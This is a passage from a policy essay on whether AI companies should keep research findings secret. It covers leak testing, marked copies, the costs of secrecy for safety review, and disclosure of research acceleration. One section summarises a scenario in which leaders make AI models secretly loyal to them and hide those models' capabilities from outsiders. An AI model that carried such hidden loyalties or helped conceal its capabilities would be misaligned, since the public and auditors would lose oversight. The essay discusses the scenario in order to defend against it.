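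Agents therefore probably make it easier to protect a few very valuable findings, since fewer people have to work under the restrictions. But dividing up all of a company's research is probably harder with agents, because they achieve so much by reading each other's results.

RAND's experts agreed that compartments were essential and largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed much more about the costs of the higher levels. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was both necessary and expensive, but not on whether it was worth the cost for a particular organisation. The cybersecurity and intelligence specialists disagreed about shielded buildings in the same way as they did about defences against eavesdropping.

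The experts gave these opinions in 2025, when people still did most of the research. If agents now let ten people do work that once took a hundred, a company can shield a few rooms instead of a whole building and restrict the travel of far fewer people. The physical measures would then cost much less, though each of the ten would be a more attractive target for a spy.

### Testing whether the compartments work

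At ISL4, RAND recommends that independent assessors try to breach each compartment separately. They look for incorrect settings, forgotten ways in and routine work that crosses from one compartment to another. For agents, the assessors could put an invented finding in ALPINE's memory and then ask SUMMIT's agents questions that might reveal it. If each question had a 1% chance of revealing the finding, 300 questions would have a 95% chance of exposing the leak. If the chance were only 0.1%, the same test would probably miss the leak, yet an insider who asked 1,000 questions would have a 63% chance of getting the secret. Automated tests take little effort to run, so a company should ask many more questions than an insider could ask without attracting attention.

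Access logs can reveal a thief who collects too much. For agents, the logs need to record who assigned the task, what the agent read and what it told that person. RAND's third level includes software that learns how each person or system normally behaves and flags large changes. An agent may normally read thousands of records, so the software would have to compare it with other agents doing similar work. At ISL4, the company also keeps important logs on media that nobody can overwrite, which makes it harder for an intruder to hide. Access logs would not show that an employee had described a finding to a friend.

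Marked copies can help identify the source of a leak. RAND suggests giving each person or team a slightly different version of a recipe, for example with a few changed settings, and watching for those versions elsewhere. Seven harmless details with two options each make 128 versions. Thieves can defeat this by comparing two copies or by passing on only the idea. A trick that fits in 200 characters has almost no room for marks. The changed details must also be harmless, or the company's own agents may draw false conclusions from them.

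When a rival starts using the same method, the company has to work out whether the rival stole it. Timing is weak evidence. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the finding has leaked, and the rival releases a model that uses it within two months. If such a release is three times as likely after a leak as without one, the chance of a leak rises only to 43%. Finding the marks from a marked copy would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a thief would keep all seven marks half the time, and an independent inventor would match them by luck once in 128 times. Finding all seven in the rival's recipe would then raise the chance from 20% to 94%. But rivals seldom publish their recipes, so the company may never be able to look for the marks. The marks should also be chosen at random, because otherwise the rival's agents might make the same obvious choices as the company's own.

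The company could also give the problem to 50 research agents that have access only to public information and use a model that has never been trained on the finding. If 30 of them discovered the method, the rival's agents could easily have discovered it too. If none did, theft would be more likely, although the rival might have better agents or have spent longer on the problem. The company could run this test as soon as it makes a discovery, and if most of the agents succeed, it may decide that the finding doesn't need a compartment.

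## What secrecy costs, and which findings should be shared

Compartments slow down a company's own researchers, and the company can weigh that delay against the value of its lead. It has less reason to consider how its secrecy hinders people outside the company, such as safety researchers who can't check its results and regulators who can't tell how fast its AI is improving.

### Fewer people to notice mistakes

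A research agent may report a result that is wrong, or discover a training method that works but has a harmful side effect. Suppose each person who reads about the method has a 2% chance of noticing the problem. The table compares the chance that someone notices it with the risk of a leak, using Dean's estimate that one person in 200 is leaking secrets.

| People who can read the finding | Chance that none is leaking | Chance that at least one notices the problem |
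|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 18% |
| 100 | 61% | 87% |
| 300 | 22% | 99.8% |

On these numbers, a group small enough to keep the secret will usually miss the problem. If a company chose its ten people well enough that each had a 20% chance of noticing, the group's chance would rise to 89%. But ten people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. Agents can check each other's work, though copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

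AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, is about AI that matches the best people at every intellectual task. Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether such a system was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, and the project relied on a few insiders' calculations that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to have similar arguments, with fewer calculations and more speculation. He thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into the problem if outsiders could study the models and the companies' safety arguments.

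The essay is mainly about secret models, but secret training methods cause a similar problem. Outside researchers can test a model's behaviour without knowing how the company trained it, though they will find it harder to guess where to look for faults.

### What outsiders can learn about the pace of research

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that safety testing before release, as is done for cars and toys, is inadequate for AI. Cars and toys mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The public then bears a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't accepted. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Mythos Preview, a model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic had it available internally for at least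 six weeks before announcing it. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after first having it.

METR recently had an unusually close look inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR, which took no payment, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

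METR published this conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the evaluators disclose there that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. The evaluators could say where their findings depended on redacted evidence, and they listed what they could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

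A company's own summary can also leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August with the private version of the same report, which METR read. Anthropic said publicly that its research was not yet twice as fast. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

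The difference matters because a doubling of progress is one of the conditions for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but saw only the public version of the assessment, and like other outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

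### Whistleblowers and concentrated power

An employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. If the employee does realise it and takes a document to a regulator, the monitoring and marked copies that the company uses to catch spies could help it identify them. California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities. But a company might not have given those employees access to the part of the project where the danger was.

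Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how secrecy could help a few people seize power. Executives or senior officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems on security grounds and might be able to hide how capable those systems were. As AI replaced researchers, fewer people would need access, until perhaps only the leaders had it. They could then instruct the AI to make later models secretly loyal to them, with no human researchers left to refuse or warn the public. This scenario requires AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as strategic planning and hacking.

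Keeping findings secret would strengthen these leaders' position, because nobody else would know how to build an equally capable model or be able to check how they had built theirs. Forethought recommends that auditors look for hidden loyalties in a model, its training data and its training code. That code is also the most exact record of many findings, so auditors couldn't do this check if the code were kept in a compartment they had no access to.

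Forethought still wants strong security, including controls that bind senior executives. It also wants companies to share information about how they use their computing power and what their models can do, and to give several independent groups access to the models. A company could do all of this without publishing its training methods.

### Brundage and Muffett on the limits of secrecy

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that companies can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He is more hopeful about weights. Almost nobody needs to handle the file directly, so a company can lock it in a data centre and let people use the model through a closely guarded connection. The private keys that secure much of the internet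 show that this can work, because their owners keep them safe while billions of people depend on them.

Brundage doesn't extend this argument to findings, and suspects that protecting a large share of them would be too burdensome, though some probably deserve temporary protection. Brundage's warnings about the burden of security apply even more to findings than to weights. A company couldn't accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring a security clearance for everyone at the leading American companies isn't viable either, because many essential staff are not citizens. The vetting at RAND's ISL5 would therefore be practical only for small groups.

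Brundage worries less about leaked findings because they are useful only with chips, which governments can control, and because their value is in producing or using better weights, which companies can protect. This is a good argument when the thief has little hardware, but a well-funded laboratory could still use stolen findings to train its own model, even if the victim's weights were secure.

Alec Muffett, a veteran software engineer, expects strict controls to fail. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he compares RAND's advice on weights with past attempts to control the Unix operating system's source code, cryptography, and the copying of music and films. AT&T let universities have the Unix code under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored them and passed copies to each other. By about 1995, Linux, whose code anyone could read and change, had become a credible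 replacement, and companies selling Unix responded too late. He concludes that the way to stay ahead is to give work away and innovate faster than everyone else.

Muffett applies the Unix example to weights, but it fits findings better because source code shows how to build something. However, AT&T had given its code to many universities, while a company can limit a finding to ten employees. The comparison with music and films is even weaker because every customer had a copy.

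Linux was a newly written system, so its success is more like rediscovery than theft. Something similar happened in cryptography. In 1973, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented an encryption method that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT independently invented the same method in 1977. A four-year lead is too short for a government that hoped to keep the secret forever, but it is far more than an AI company needs to stay six months ahead.

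Muffett's examples are therefore better evidence against permanent secrecy than against short delays. They also count against secrecy only if the aim is technological leadership. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast may not want companies to adopt the strategy that speeds it up most.

### How leaks can reduce the time for safety work

In OpenAI's early days, its founders discussed a safety argument for withholding findings. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, argued that if AI began to improve very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as powerful AI came closer. Sutskever's argument was about findings from the start, unlike Brundage's and Muffett's.

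A lead can also give a careful developer time to work on safety. In the earlier five-case comparison, the victim ended the year 5.8 times as efficient as the thief if nothing leaked. If the victim then paused its research on making AI more capable, the thief would need about 19 months to catch up at its own pace. With a monthly leak, the thief would catch up in one month.

The extra time improves safety only if the company uses it. After the Hugging Face incident this summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environments. Even a laboratory that had a leak every month could take a pause that short.

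Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because it might intensify the race and help someone who cut corners on safety, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. Similarly, the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project's work even though it was kept secret from Congress.

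This is a better argument for announcing what models can do than for publishing how to build them. A rival that is working as hard as it can will still move faster if it learns a better method. Smaller developers also don't have a state's spies, so secrecy may stop them from learning a method even if it doesn't stop China.

### Disclosure that needs no secrets

A company can tell the public how fast its research is progressing without explaining its methods. OpenAI has published its agents' running time and success rates. It also reported the effect of requiring its Astra model to run in more secure research environments in August. In the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall. A regulator can learn from these figures that restricting one model mostly moved the work to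 others, and publishing them wouldn't help a rival train anything.

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report publicly on their progress toward recursive self-improvement. In its own reporting, it balances openness against protecting security and proprietary information. A law with the same exception would achieve little if each company could decide what counted as proprietary.

Google revealed even less of its methods when it reported no significant end-to-end acceleration. Google and OpenAI also chose different measures, so outsiders can't tell from them which company is speeding up more. A shared index would help, and Anthropic and OpenAI each have their own version of Epoch AI's index of ability. People could still disagree about the results, though. METR used Anthropic's version to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval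 from 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Developers can share more with regulators than with the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Kokotajlo would go much further. He would have companies publish their best internal test scores and their case for why the models are safe, and let employees criticise that case publicly without approval. He would also have them give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models that staff use internally, under heavy monitoring. This last proposal carries the most risk for findings. If outsiders are as likely to leak as Dean assumes employees are, ten thousand of them would include about 50 leakers. They could distil the models, and they could also learn restricted findings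 from any model trained on them.

### A finding that improves both safety and capability

Some findings make AI both safer and more capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as a method that improves both a model's usefulness and its alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Publishing the method helped other developers improve both their models' behavior and the products they sell.

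Suppose a company's agents discover a training method that makes models much less likely to hide their mistakes and cuts the cost of training by a tenth. Rivals would discover it themselves in eight months, so by the earlier formula it is worth 10% × 8 = 0.8 months of a rival's computing. The table compares four options, assuming ten employees know the method.

| Option | Gain to each rival | Who can check the method | When rivals' models become safer |
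|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 months of computing | Anyone | As soon as rivals adopt it |
| Share with 40 vetted outsiders | None, unless it leaks | 50 people | After about eight months |
| Publish after four months | 0.4 months | Ten people, then anyone | After about four months |
| Withhold | None, unless it leaks | Ten people | After about eight months |

Waiting four months halves the rivals' gain, but it also halves how much sooner their models become safer. A delay is more useful if the company uses it to do something, such as test the method for side effects in larger runs. If the finding reveals a weakness in other developers' models, those developers could use the delay to fix it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

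Sharing the method with 40 vetted outsiders raises the chance that somebody notices a problem from 18% to 64%, if each reader again has a 2% chance. It also raises the chance that somebody is leaking from 5% to 22%, if outsiders are as likely to leak as employees. This is a good option when the main danger comes from the company's own models. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such a group can publish a conclusion even when most of the evidence stays secret. But sharing with a vetted group doesn't make rivals' models safer unless the group includes their staff, who would then also learn how to train models more cheaply.

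If the main danger comes from rivals' models, publishing now is probably best in this example, because the rivals would gain less than a month of computing and would have the method within eight months anyway. That would change if the method halved the cost of training, because each rival would then gain four months of computing. Withholding makes most sense for a method that would greatly help a reckless developer and that nobody else is likely to discover for years.

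The company might also be able to publish only part of the finding. It could release a test that detects hidden mistakes and announce that training can reduce them, but keep the training method secret. Other developers could then check their own models. They would also know that a solution existed, which would help them find it, much as rivals learned from the release of o1 that long reasoning worked.

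Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, and call whether to spread broadly useful ones "highly contested". A company that decides alone what to share has a commercial reason to describe a valuable method as too dangerous to publish. The company could ask the vetted outsiders who check a safety finding to also judge its reasons for withholding the finding, and to say publicly if they disagree.
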